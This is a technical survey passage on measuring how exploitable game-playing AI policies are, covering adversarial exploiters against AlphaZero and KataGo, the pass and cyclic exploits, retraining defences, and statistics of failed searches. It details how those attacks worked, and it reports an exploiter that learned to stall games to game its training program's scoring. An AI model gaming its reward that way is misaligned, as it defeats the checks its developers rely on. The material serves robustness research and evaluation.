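### Two AlphaZero agents

*Approximate Exploitability* trained two Go agents by AlphaZero's method and ran ISMCTS-BR on them. One agent's network learned to predict the final result of each game. The other's learned to match the estimate it would make 25 moves later. Before each move, each agent examined 800 positions in a tree search (800 visits). To save time, the exploiter's own search predicted the agents' replies from their networks alone.

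When the exploiter trained directly against the agents at full strength, it won about 20% of its games against the final-result agent and 40% against the 25-step agent. The final-result agent won only 23.25% of its games against the 25-step agent. The paper concludes that the weaker agent was less exploitable, and warns that a developer who keeps the winner of a match may deploy the more vulnerable program.

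That can happen, but these numbers are poor evidence for it. Both win rates are under 50%, so neither gives a useful bound. The match between the two agents gives a better bound, because the 25-step agent is also a legal opponent and won 76.75% of the games. The final-result agent is therefore exploitable for at least $2 \times 0.7675 - 1 = 0.535$, whereas the trained exploiter's result gives a lower bound of only −0.6. The training runs do show that this learner had more difficulty beating the weaker agent.

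The estimate rose a great deal when the researchers made the task easier at the start. They first trained the exploiter against AlphaZero with a single visit, then continued training the same network against AlphaZero with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. The researchers report results of "around 90%" in the text of the paper. From the paper's learning curves, Wang and colleagues give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The 65% is comparable with the earlier 20% and 40%, which also came from games at 800 visits.

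Nobody outside the company could test how strong this AlphaZero was. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other programs with known ratings, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best human.

### How the attack on KataGo worked

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could run its network on any position, but their method didn't use the network's weights.

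Their exploiter played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Like ISMCTS-BR, it used a tree search that queried the target on the target's turns, here by sampling a move from KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when KataGo plays without search, but inaccurately when it plays with search. An accurate version would run KataGo's whole search at each of those turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

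The exploiter started from random weights, partly so that it would explore odd strategies instead of becoming another good Go player. It used KataGo's training method, which makes it possible to learn from lost games because the network predicts more than the winner. For example, it also predicts which player will own each point on the board, and a lost game provides data about that too. The exploiter's network was small and needed about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network did to evaluate a position.

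As with AlphaZero, the exploiter trained against its target in stages. KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network, so Wang and colleagues could begin with an early, weaker version. They moved on to a later one whenever the exploiter's win rate passed a threshold. In the longest run, which had 28 stages, they began to increase KataGo's visits once the exploiter could beat the latest version when KataGo played without search. They eventually raised the visits to 131,072.

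### Passing too early

The first exploit relied on how games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and under the computer rules KataGo used, the score then depends on the stones still on the board. The exploiter secured one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere, in areas KataGo dominated. KataGo passed without capturing them, the exploiter passed too, and KataGo got no points for the areas where those stones remained.

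Against KataGo without search, the exploiter won 99.9% of its games. Training the exploiter took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average a win of 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo lost under the computer rules it had trained with, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. Human players would probably still call this cheating, because they usually agree on which stones are dead before counting, and by that standard KataGo had won.

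When KataGo searched with eight visits, the exploiter's win rate fell to 15%, although much of that drop came from its poor model of KataGo. The same network won 88% of games when its search simulated KataGo's search correctly. At 16 visits it won only 8% even with the accurate model, and by 32 visits the exploit had stopped working.

### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues then blocked the exploit by hand. The patched KataGo could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was unconditionally its own. It played about as well as before, and the old exploiter lost all 1,600 evaluation games against it. The researchers then trained a new exploiter against the patched program with the same method, and it won all 1,048 of its games against the version without search. Testing only the old exploiter would have missed this weakness.

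The new exploit gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group in time, but for most of the game its network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

This exploiter also beat KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the original, unpatched program is already superhuman at a few hundred visits, and the exploiter won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the exploiter won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

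The search used much more computation this time: 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training computation. The estimate depended heavily on how long the search continued. After 164 GPU-days, about 1% of KataGo's training computation, the exploiter had only just learned to beat KataGo without search. At 4.7% it won 64.6% of its games against the patched version at 4,096 visits, and at 7.6% it won 94%. The rest of the search, nearly half of its computation, added less than two percentage points.

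The exploiter's average margin of defeat against KataGo at 4,096 visits shrank gradually before its win rate rose sharply. The win rate alone would have given little warning of that rise, which suggests that a researcher whose exploiter keeps losing should also look at the scores.

Both exploiters beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to human amateurs. This rules out the explanation that Wang and colleagues had found a way to train a better Go player with less compute.

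People can also learn the cyclic exploit. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the exploiter's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone else on a public server. The researcher also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. The trained exploiter, which had not trained against Leela Zero, had won only 6.1% of its games against it, so this win rate was a poor guide to how well the strategy could work.

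### Retraining against a defended KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the cyclic exploit was under way, and they later added more such positions. This worked against the old exploiter, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The old exploiter won no games against a network trained on the cyclic positions, but it won 92% after they retrained it against that network. Retraining took 8% of the computation used for the defence, and the exploiter still relied on a variant of the same strategy.

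The 92% win rate is the most quoted result, but Tseng and colleagues report lower rates against targets that search more. The table shows cyclic exploiters against successive KataGo networks. The last column compares the exploiter's total training compute, including that of any earlier exploiter it started from, with the target's.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on cyclic positions | Visits | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training cost |
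|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The original exploiter's cost is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of what KataGo cost to train.)

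From May 2023 on, the exploiters' win rate at 4,096 visits rises as the defence gets longer. Differences between the searches for an exploiter are a more likely explanation than KataGo becoming easier to exploit by training against the exploit. The exploiter that Tseng and colleagues trained for the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The one they had trained for the December network won only 27%, after nearly four times as much retraining. So the 27% was too low, and some of the apparent difference between the two networks came from the searches. Tseng and colleagues guess that the December exploiter happened to find a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve by small steps, and that its long curriculum slowed it down. They stopped the run against the May 2024 network while its win rate was still rising, so the 56% could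 well be too low too.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, cites the 65% and 27% as signs that attacks on the December network are harder to carry out but that its defences are incomplete. The second claim is well supported. The first is probably right too, since the original exploiter did much better against the undefended network, but the 27% overstates how much harder the attacks are.

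Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness by training another exploiter from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered the cyclic strategy. This "gift" exploiter learned to set up positions where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

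Partway through training, the gift exploiter had also learned to drag games out until they hit the move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. Some of those games might have been losses for the exploiter if played out. The researchers counted unfinished games as losses, then as worse than losses, and the exploiter stopped stalling. Without that correction, it might have learned to exploit the training program's scoring rather than weaknesses in KataGo.

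KataGo's developers added positions from the gift exploiter and the December exploiter to its training in February 2024. By May, the gift exploiter's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the December exploiter's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The 75% and 56% in the table are later results.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate attacks by training a KataGo network and an exploiter against each other over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the network partly on games against the latest exploiter, then retrained the exploiter against the improved network. Games against the exploiter made up 18% of the network's training games, a far larger share than KataGo's developers had used.

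Each new network soon beat the exploiter it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the ninth and last exploiter beat the ninth network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that exploiter took 26% as much compute in total as training the network.

The middle rounds show that a failed search can make a network look harder to exploit than it is. The fifth, sixth and eighth exploiters did badly against the networks they had trained against, but the ninth exploiter beat all nine networks, including those three, even when the networks searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues believe that the three networks were no more robust than the final one and that their exploiters had got stuck in local minima, where no small change to the strategy improves it.

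Another, simpler explanation for the sixth and eighth exploiters is that they had relatively little training. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Whether the exploiters got stuck or ran out of time, the networks had a weakness that the search missed.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate exploiter against the ninth network, to test the defence against an attack that hadn't developed alongside it. They again started from the early, non-cyclic version. The new exploiter learned another form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using 5% of the compute used to train the network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The ninth exploiter won 59% at 4,096 visits, so the new exploiter's result alone would have made the network look much safer than it was.

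The ordinary June 2022 KataGo did better still, winning 66% of its games against the ninth network when each used 4,096 visits. As with the two AlphaZero agents, the best lower bound at that setting came from a good player not trained as an exploiter. However, it took about three times as much compute to train as the ninth exploiter. Its wins also show that the ninth network had lost some general playing strength, which is a different problem from having a blind spot.

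### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that had lost to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

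Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic exploiter, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. So the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the strategy. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem.

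Training the retrained exploiter took more than four times as much compute as training its target, the transformer, though most of that compute had gone into the earlier attack on KataGo. The retraining alone took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer. These ratios are high, but the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, which is little by KataGo's standards.

### Three definitions of robustness

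Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness to use alongside the win rate.

A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently do substantially better by taking over some of its decisions at any point in a game. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person must choose the better move deliberately and without hindsight. KataGo fails this test badly. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur who took over at the right moment would defend against their attacks almost every time, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring.

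Training-compute robustness is the least computation that anyone could use to train a successful exploiter. Suppose that the exploiter may use no more computation per move than the target $\pi$. For a training run $t$, let $C(t)$ be its computing cost and $w(t)$ the win rate of the exploiter it produces. The robustness at level $p$ is then

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{t\,:\,w(t)\,\ge\,1-p} C(t).$$

Nobody can try every possible training run, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on this minimum. At the 50% level, the bound is never more than the compute used to train the target, because a second copy of the target would win half the games. The May 2024 KataGo network, playing at 65,536 visits, lost 56% of its games to an exploiter trained with 9% as much compute, so its robustness at the 50% level is at most 9% of its own training compute. For the ninth network of the simulated contest, the bound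 at 4,096 visits is 26% of its training compute. At 65,536 visits, the ninth exploiter won 42% of its games, which is too low to give any bound at the 50% level.

The 9% and 26% are both upper bounds, and an attack that used less compute would lower the bound for either network. They therefore don't show that the second network is about three times as robust. The definition also counts only the compute used to train a policy, and a person who has learned the cyclic strategy from published games needs none.

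Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an attack as its search increases. Tseng and colleagues plot the target's win rate against the exploiter as the target's visits increase, and compare this with how fast the target improves against a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed. The target isn't robust in this sense if it needs much more search to beat the exploiter than to beat the copy. The measure depends on the exploiter. Giving the ninth network eight times as many visits cut the separately trained exploiter's win rate from 81% to 4%, but giving it 16 times as many cut the ninth exploiter's win rate only from 59% to 42%. None of the defended programs did well on this measure against its strongest exploiter.

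### KataGo after May 2024

KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture in the same month as the last network in the table. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because that would have required adapting their software, so their 56% applies to a network that is no longer the strongest. What happened in 2023 and 2024 suggests that a network trained on positions from the published attacks would probably beat the published exploiters, but it gives little reason to expect the network to beat a retrained exploiter. The larger networks may have made this harder to test.

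A common complaint about this approach is that it takes too much computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that both ISMCTS-BR and the KataGo attack rely on computationally intensive tree search, and it offers a method called MADRID that needs less computation. MADRID looks for a varied set of situations where a policy plays badly, without training an exploiter. It could suggest where to attack a program like KataGo. To turn its findings into a lower bound on exploitability, someone would still have to show that an opponent can steer the game into those situations by legal play, a step that took Wang and colleagues 2,223 GPU-days.

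## How to judge a search that found no exploiter

Wang and colleagues' second exploiter eventually won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but after 164 GPU-days of training it had only just learned to beat KataGo without search. A team with less money might have stopped there, tested the exploiter against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and reported finding no way to beat it.

Most researchers have far smaller budgets, and many of their searches end with an exploiter that loses or roughly breaks even. This result is good evidence that the policy is strong only if the search would probably have beaten a weak one.

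### What a failure does to the odds

Suppose that before the search, we think it equally likely that the target does or doesn't have a serious weakness, meaning one that costs it more than some amount fixed in advance. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds such a weakness if there is one. If there is none, the search fails for certain. Calling a policy "sound" if it has no serious weakness, Bayes' rule gives

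$$\frac{P(\text{weak} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{sound})} \times (1 - d).$$

With a detection rate of 30%, a failed search lowers the odds that the target has a serious weakness from 1 to 0.7, which is a probability of $0.7/1.7$, or 41%. With a detection rate of 90%, the probability falls to $0.1/1.1$, or 9%. The result also depends on what we believed beforehand, as the table shows.

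| Detection rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 86% | 99% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

The last column applies to Go, where Wang and colleagues took it for granted that any program has weak spots. Someone who is 99% sure that a program has one should still be 91% sure after a failed search with a 90% detection rate. In a game like that, a failed search is much better evidence of how hard the weaknesses are to find than of whether they exist.

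Past successes give a rough idea of the detection rate. With 56 bet sizes, LBR beat all five of the abstraction-based poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested by large margins. The detection rate could still be as low as 55%, since a method with that rate would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, if DeepStack was initially as likely as not to have a serious weakness, LBR's failure to find one leaves a 31% chance that it does. Even that figure assumes that DeepStack would have the same kind of weakness as the older programs, and it was designed to avoid the practices that made them exploitable.

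### Repeating the search

Ten independent searches, each with a 30% chance of detecting a serious weakness, would all miss it only 2.8% of the time. If the probability of such a weakness was 50% before the searches, it falls to under 3% when all ten fail. Repeating a search that uses little compute therefore appears to work as well as running one excellent search, given enough repetitions.

But ten runs of the same algorithm from the same starting point aren't independent. Suppose the algorithm finds half of all serious weaknesses in 60% of its runs and can never find the other half, perhaps because they require a kind of play it doesn't explore. Its detection rate in a single run is still 30%. Ten failures practically rule out a weakness of the first kind, but they are no evidence at all against the second:

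$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{10 failures}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.5 + 1} \approx 33\%.$$

An eleventh run would be a waste of money. A different method with the same average detection rate could be worth far more.

People can provide that different method. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes both kinds of search on policies for fighting games such as Street Fighter. Exploiters trained with PPO beat every policy. Human players also beat the policies fairly consistently with some simple tactics, such as a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks. If the PPO exploiters had failed, an afternoon with human players would probably have been more informative than another PPO run.

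However, no number of failed searches can guarantee that a policy is hard to exploit, because a failed search doesn't limit the error in the estimate. According to *Virtual Double Oracle*, a guarantee requires certifying the value of the best response in each seat to within a known error. The error in the total is then at most the sum of those two errors.

### Too few games, and too many exploiters

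Uncertainty about the search is separate from uncertainty about the final score. If an exploiter plays 1,000 games and wins none, its true win rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

with 95% confidence. That limit applies to this exploiter and no other. The early-passing exploiter's 1,600 straight losses to the patched KataGo put its win rate below 0.2%, but another million games would have brought nobody closer to the cyclic weakness.

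In poker, sampling error can also make a winning exploiter appear to lose. One of the LBR tests against DeepStack had a margin of error of 219 mbb/h. With that margin, an exploiter whose true win rate is 150 mbb/h would show a loss in about 9% of such tests.

Researchers are likely to make the opposite mistake when they train several exploiters and report the best score. Suppose that ten exploiters each have a 50% chance of winning any game against a Go program, and each plays 100 games. The best of the ten scores will be about 58% on average. By the formula for Go, this suggests an exploitability of at least 0.15, although none of the exploiters has found a weakness. If the top scorer then plays 1,000 new games, its score in those games will probably be within three percentage points of 50%. The researchers have to leave out the original 100 games, because including them would keep some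 of the luck.

The more games each exploiter plays, the less luck inflates the best one's score. *NashDreamer* tests each exploiter over 100,000 games and reports the best of ten, without retesting the winner on new games. If payoffs range from −1 to 1 per game, luck in this selection can add only about 0.005 per seat on average. The lowest reported value is 0.168 for the two seats together, so the lack of a retest hardly affects the results.

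### A fixed budget and ten seeds

*NashDreamer* is a method for learning hidden-information games from fewer real games by training partly on games generated by a learned model of the rules. The researchers tested it with two learning algorithms, MMD and RNaD, which both discourage a policy from moving too far from a reference policy. They could calculate NashConv exactly in three games but not in 13-card Goofspiel or in Battleships on a five-by-five board, so they trained exploiters for those two.

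The researchers froze each policy and trained ten PPO exploiters against it in each seat, using different random seeds. Each exploiter trained for 3,000 steps, a tenth as many as the final policies had. For each policy, they added the highest scores from the two seats. Because they had trained each kind of policy ten times and saved three versions each time, the experiment needed 6,000 exploiters. All the experiments for the paper, including unreported ones, took only about four weeks of computing time.

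The paper also gives the average over the ten exploiters, which is roughly what a single run would have found. The table has both estimates of NashConv for the final policies.

| Training method | Goofspiel, best of ten | Goofspiel, average | Battleships, best of ten | Battleships, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD within NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
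| RNaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| RNaD with stored games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| RNaD within NashDreamer | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

In Goofspiel, the average run against the MMD policies found 93% as much exploitability as the best of ten runs. Against RNaD within NashDreamer, which had the lowest estimated exploitability, the average run found only 55% as much as the best. The absolute gap was about the same for every policy, so it was a much larger share of a small estimate.

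A weak search can make a good policy look even better by comparison. The MMD policies were 7.4 times as exploitable as those from RNaD within NashDreamer when measured by the average run, but 4.4 times when measured by the best of ten. We don't know what the ratio would be with a hundred seeds or a longer budget, but it could easily fall further.

The researchers also check for searches that clearly fell short. An exploiter could always copy the target's own policy for the exploiter's seat, so a best response must earn at least as much as the target earns in that seat against itself. They flag any result below this level, which includes none of the best-of-ten results and only one of the averages, the 0.093 for RNaD within NashDreamer, where the search fell short against two of the ten trained copies. They conclude that the budget was large enough to be useful wherever the paper relies on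 it.

This is a good minimum standard, and it would catch the negative estimates that Kubíček and colleagues report for their resource-allocation game. But passing it is weak evidence that a search did well. The best response to Full Cards with two bet sizes would pass, even though LBR with 56 bet sizes won about 27 times as much from that program.

The researchers justify giving exploiters a tenth of the training by arguing that a best response is easier to find than an equilibrium, but we can't tell from this how much easier it is. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round contest in Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Running the PPO exploiters on the three games with exact values would test the budget more directly.

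The researchers warn that their estimates are comparable only with others made on the same budget. A Goofspiel policy estimated at 0.1 using exploiters trained for 1,000 steps isn't necessarily better than one estimated at 0.168 here.

### Plateaus and agreement

Researchers can train an exploiter until it stops improving instead of fixing the budget. *Mean-Field Diffuser* does this and also compares different methods. Its policies control populations of up to 10,000 agents. In two of its three test games, a single agent departs from the common policy and tries to do better. In the third, a battle between two teams on a grid, a whole team does so.

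Two of the three exploiters learn by policy gradients, one with PPO and the other with an older, simpler algorithm called REINFORCE. The third picks the action with the highest estimated value one step ahead. All three exploiters' scores levelled off within 200 rounds of training, changing by less than 1% over the last 50. The PPO and one-step exploiters reached at least 97% of REINFORCE's score in the first two games and at least 94% in the battle game. Each score is an average over 1,000 games.

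One of the paper's captions calls the result a "tight" lower bound. The paper gives no exact value for comparison, so the evidence for tightness is the plateau and the agreement. In one of the games, each agent chooses between two moves and earns more for matching its neighbours. A best response should be easy to calculate there, and calculating it would show whether agreement at 97% means that the exploiters are close to a best response.

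The battle game is harder to judge. A game can last 1,000 steps, with 21 possible actions at each. Suppose a weakness only shows up after the exploiter makes 20 particular moves in a row, with just two moves to choose from each time. An exploiter that begins by moving at random has about one chance in a million of making them in any one game. In 50,000 games, it has less than a 5% chance of ever being rewarded for them. Three such exploiters would all miss the weakness 87% of the time. They could then all level off at the same score, and more training of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

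When several methods find no exploiter, their agreement is more convincing if we expect them to fail in different ways. PPO and REINFORCE both improve a policy by small steps, so both can get stuck at a mediocre strategy when no series of small improvements leads to a much better one. The one-step exploiter is a more useful check on them, although it can't plan a long sequence of actions unless its value estimates already reflect the reward at the end.

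The win rate at which the curve flattens also matters. An exploiter that levels off at 90% has at least found a weakness, though a better one may exist. An exploiter that never wins may have had nothing to learn from, like the one that Timbers and colleagues trained against their stronger chess programs. Even an exploiter whose win rate rose before flattening may only have reached a local optimum, as several of Tseng and colleagues' Go exploiters probably did.

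### Testing the search on weaknesses we know about

The most direct way to estimate a search's detection rate is to run it on targets with known weaknesses. If the game is small enough, researchers can calculate exactly the most any opponent could win from each target and report the exploiter's winnings as a share of that maximum.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, did this for a poker agent that studies an opponent's earlier hands and adjusts its play. They wrote 14 flawed opponents for Kuhn poker, including one that always folds and one that bets recklessly, and published all of their action probabilities. The agent trained against seven of them, and the other seven were used only in testing.

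The ceilings for the seven training opponents average 0.41 chips per hand, and the agent won about 0.38, or 94% of the ceiling. For the seven unfamiliar opponents, the ceilings average 0.20 and the agent won 0.10, about half. In Leduc hold'em, the corresponding shares are roughly 72% and 60%, if the paper's "big blinds" and "chips" are the same unit. So the agent could exploit opponents it hadn't seen before, but testing it only on the training opponents would have overestimated how well.

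During training, the agent's winnings from the unfamiliar Kuhn opponents seemed almost flat, but its average share of the ceiling rose steadily. It was improving against opponents from whom nobody could win much, so those gains barely affected the average in chips.

AlphaExploitem has to work out its opponent's style during play, which is harder than training against one fixed target. So these shares aren't detection rates for the searches in earlier sections, but the same test would work for those searches. The test's main limitation is that exact ceilings exist only for small games or very simple opponents. ISMCTS-BR did well on such tests in small games, yet it won far less from Slumbot than LBR had, though the two may have played different copies of Slumbot.

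Planting a weakness partly solves this problem. The researcher takes a strong policy, preferably one that earlier searches failed to beat, and makes it play badly in one kind of situation. A second team then runs its usual search without being told what changed. Repeating this with many different weaknesses gives a detection rate for policies of realistic strength in the full-size game.

Kuhn poker shows how to choose a plant. In equilibrium, a player in the second seat who holds the queen calls a bet one-third of the time. Suppose we change this so that the player always folds the queen to a bet. A first player with the jack used to lose one chip on average whether or not they bet. Now a bet wins one chip whenever the opponent has the queen and loses two when the opponent has the king, for an average loss of only half a chip. The first player gets the jack on a third of the deals, so the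 weakness is worth

$$\tfrac13\left[\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-2) - (-1)\right] = \tfrac16 \text{ of a chip per hand.}$$

An equilibrium player in the first seat gains nothing from the change, because the extra profit from occasionally bluffing with the jack exactly offsets the loss from the queen no longer calling bets with the king. An exploiter that wins more than usual against this target must have found a weakness that ordinary good play doesn't exploit.

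Many flawed opponents don't have this property. Murgoci and colleagues include a Kuhn player that always bets the queen but never opens the betting with a jack or a king. Their equilibrium policy wins 0.166 chips per hand from this player, 76% of the ceiling, without any search for weaknesses. Against their reckless bettor, the same policy wins nothing, although the ceiling is 0.25. The reckless bettor is a much better test of a search, since a policy can profit from it only by departing from equilibrium play.

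In a larger game, the researcher may be unable to calculate the value of a planted weakness. They can instead write an exploiter that uses the weakness and measure its winnings, which gives a lower bound on that value. This also confirms that an opponent can reach the weakness by legal play, which matters because a blunder in a position that nobody can force would be an unfair test of the search.

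Milec, Kovařík and Lisý's harder Battleships test comes close to such an experiment. Their search found the right placement in 83% of trials with one sample game per position. If the odds of a weakness were even beforehand and a search with that detection rate found nothing, the chance of a weakness would fall to about 15%. But they designed the target to demonstrate their method, and a weakness chosen by someone else might well have been harder to find.

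The number of planted weaknesses limits what anyone can conclude. A search that finds 20 out of 20 has a detection rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence, so if it later finds nothing, there could still be a 12% chance of a serious weakness. Finding two or three planted weaknesses shows little more than that the software works.

Planted weaknesses are also not a random sample of real ones. People plant mistakes that they can think of, and those are probably easier to find than the ones nobody has imagined. Old versions of a program with known weaknesses are a useful supplement. Someone with a new search method for Go could run it on the June 2022 KataGo network, without any positions from the published attacks, and see whether it discovers the cyclic exploit. This would test the method on a real weakness in a very strong program. But we only know about weaknesses that somebody has already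 found, so a method similar to the one that found them would score too well.

### Choosing between policies

Failed searches can be useful even when the detection rate is unknown. A developer choosing between two policies needs only an indication of which is less exploitable, not the exact exploitability of either. If the same search wins much less from one policy, that is some evidence that the policy is less exploitable, as long as the search isn't worse at finding its weaknesses.

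The results in *NashDreamer* support this use. Switching from the best of ten exploiters to their average changed every estimate, but it didn't change which policy had the lowest estimate in either game at any of the three stages of training. In Goofspiel, the full ranking also stayed the same. In Battleships, one neighbouring pair swapped places at each stage, but the two always differed by well within the variation between training runs.

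Direct matches in Goofspiel showed no difference in win rate between the methods, even though RNaD had about twice the estimated NashConv on its own as it did within NashDreamer. The researchers consider the trained exploiters a more reliable measure than direct matches, and that seems right for worst-case performance.

All ten exploiters used PPO, though, so the stable ranking shows only that the result wasn't due to chance. A policy could look less exploitable because its weaknesses are hard for PPO to find. Repeating the comparison with a different kind of search would test this. If the rankings disagree, the developer should use the larger of the two lower bounds on each policy's exploitability and accept that the comparison may still be wrong.

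A comparison can also fail because the search succeeds too well against every policy. In Ding's fighting games, the PPO exploiters won between 88% and 100% of their games against all six policies. One of these policies came from league training, in which some agents in a population specialise in finding the others' weaknesses, and another came from two PPO agents that learned against each other. The league policy had trained for about 14 times as many steps as the simpler policy and was rated 600 points higher, so by the usual formula it should beat the simpler policy in about 97% of games. The exploiters beat the league policy 94% of the time and the simpler one 96% of the time, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

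Nearly every exploiter won nearly every game, so the final win rate couldn't separate these policies. How long each exploiter took to start winning might have separated them, and Timbers and colleagues suggested this measure for chess and Go.

### Putting a price on an attack

A failed search can also show how expensive an attack would be. Suppose that 20 training runs, each with a different random seed and each costing $C$, all fail to beat a policy. With 95% confidence, the method's success rate per run is below

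$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%.$$

An attacker who used the same method and kept trying would then need at least seven runs on average, or $7C$ in total. This claim covers only attackers who use the same algorithm and starting point, so it doesn't matter that all the runs share them. This bound may be the most useful result for a developer whose likely attackers have modest budgets and standard tools.

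This is also the fairest way to report a failure in a game where everyone expects weaknesses. The team that stopped after 164 GPU-days could have truthfully and usefully reported that one run of this method, with about 1% of KataGo's training computation, hadn't beaten KataGo at 4,096 visits. They would have been wrong to call KataGo hard to exploit, or to assume that a larger budget would raise the win rate only slightly, because it later rose sharply.

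An estimate of the resources needed to find an exploiter also depends on the attacker's access to the policy. An attacker who can only play ordinary games on a server might need much more than Wang and colleagues, who could query KataGo's network directly. If someone obtains a copy of the program, an estimate based on server access is no longer useful.

The effort needed to exploit a policy tends to fall over time. Once a working exploiter exists, other attackers can retrain it, as Tseng and colleagues did, or learn its strategy from published games. An estimate that assumes attackers start from scratch can therefore be far too high once someone publishes an attack on a similar program.

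## Upper bounds: what can prove that a policy is hard to exploit

Proving that a policy is hard to exploit requires an upper bound, a number that the policy's exploitability can't exceed. The bound must hold for every opponent the rules allow, including those nobody has thought of.

The rules of a game set some upper bounds. If a win at Go scores 1 and a loss −1, no program is exploitable for more than 1, and a no-limit poker player with a stack of 200 big blinds can't lose more than 200 per hand. A tighter upper bound would rule out some weaknesses that a search might have missed. Researchers would also know when to stop searching. If an exploiter wins 0.24 per game and the upper bound is 0.26, further training can add at most 0.02.

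An exact best response supplies both bounds at once, but only in a game small enough to search completely.

### Low regret in self-play

CFR, the self-play method behind many poker programs, comes with an upper bound based on regret. A player's average regret is how much more they would have earned per game, in hindsight, by playing the best single policy throughout. Write $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ for the two players' average policies over all the games. In a zero-sum game their actual earnings cancel, so adding the two regrets leaves

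$$R_1 + R_2 = \max_{\tau_1} u_1(\tau_1, \bar\pi_2) + \max_{\tau_2} u_2(\bar\pi_1, \tau_2).$$

The right-hand side is the NashConv of the average policies. If each regret is below $\varepsilon$, then so is the exploitability of these policies, averaged over the two seats.

This holds for the average policy, not the latest one. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both play rock, then both play paper, then both play scissors, and repeat. They tie every round, and playing any single move throughout would have done no better, so they have no regret after each full cycle. Their average policy is the even mix, which nobody can exploit, but the move they play in any round loses to the right reply. A developer who deploys the final network from a self-play run therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

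Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR and proved that after $T$ iterations

$$R_i \le \frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

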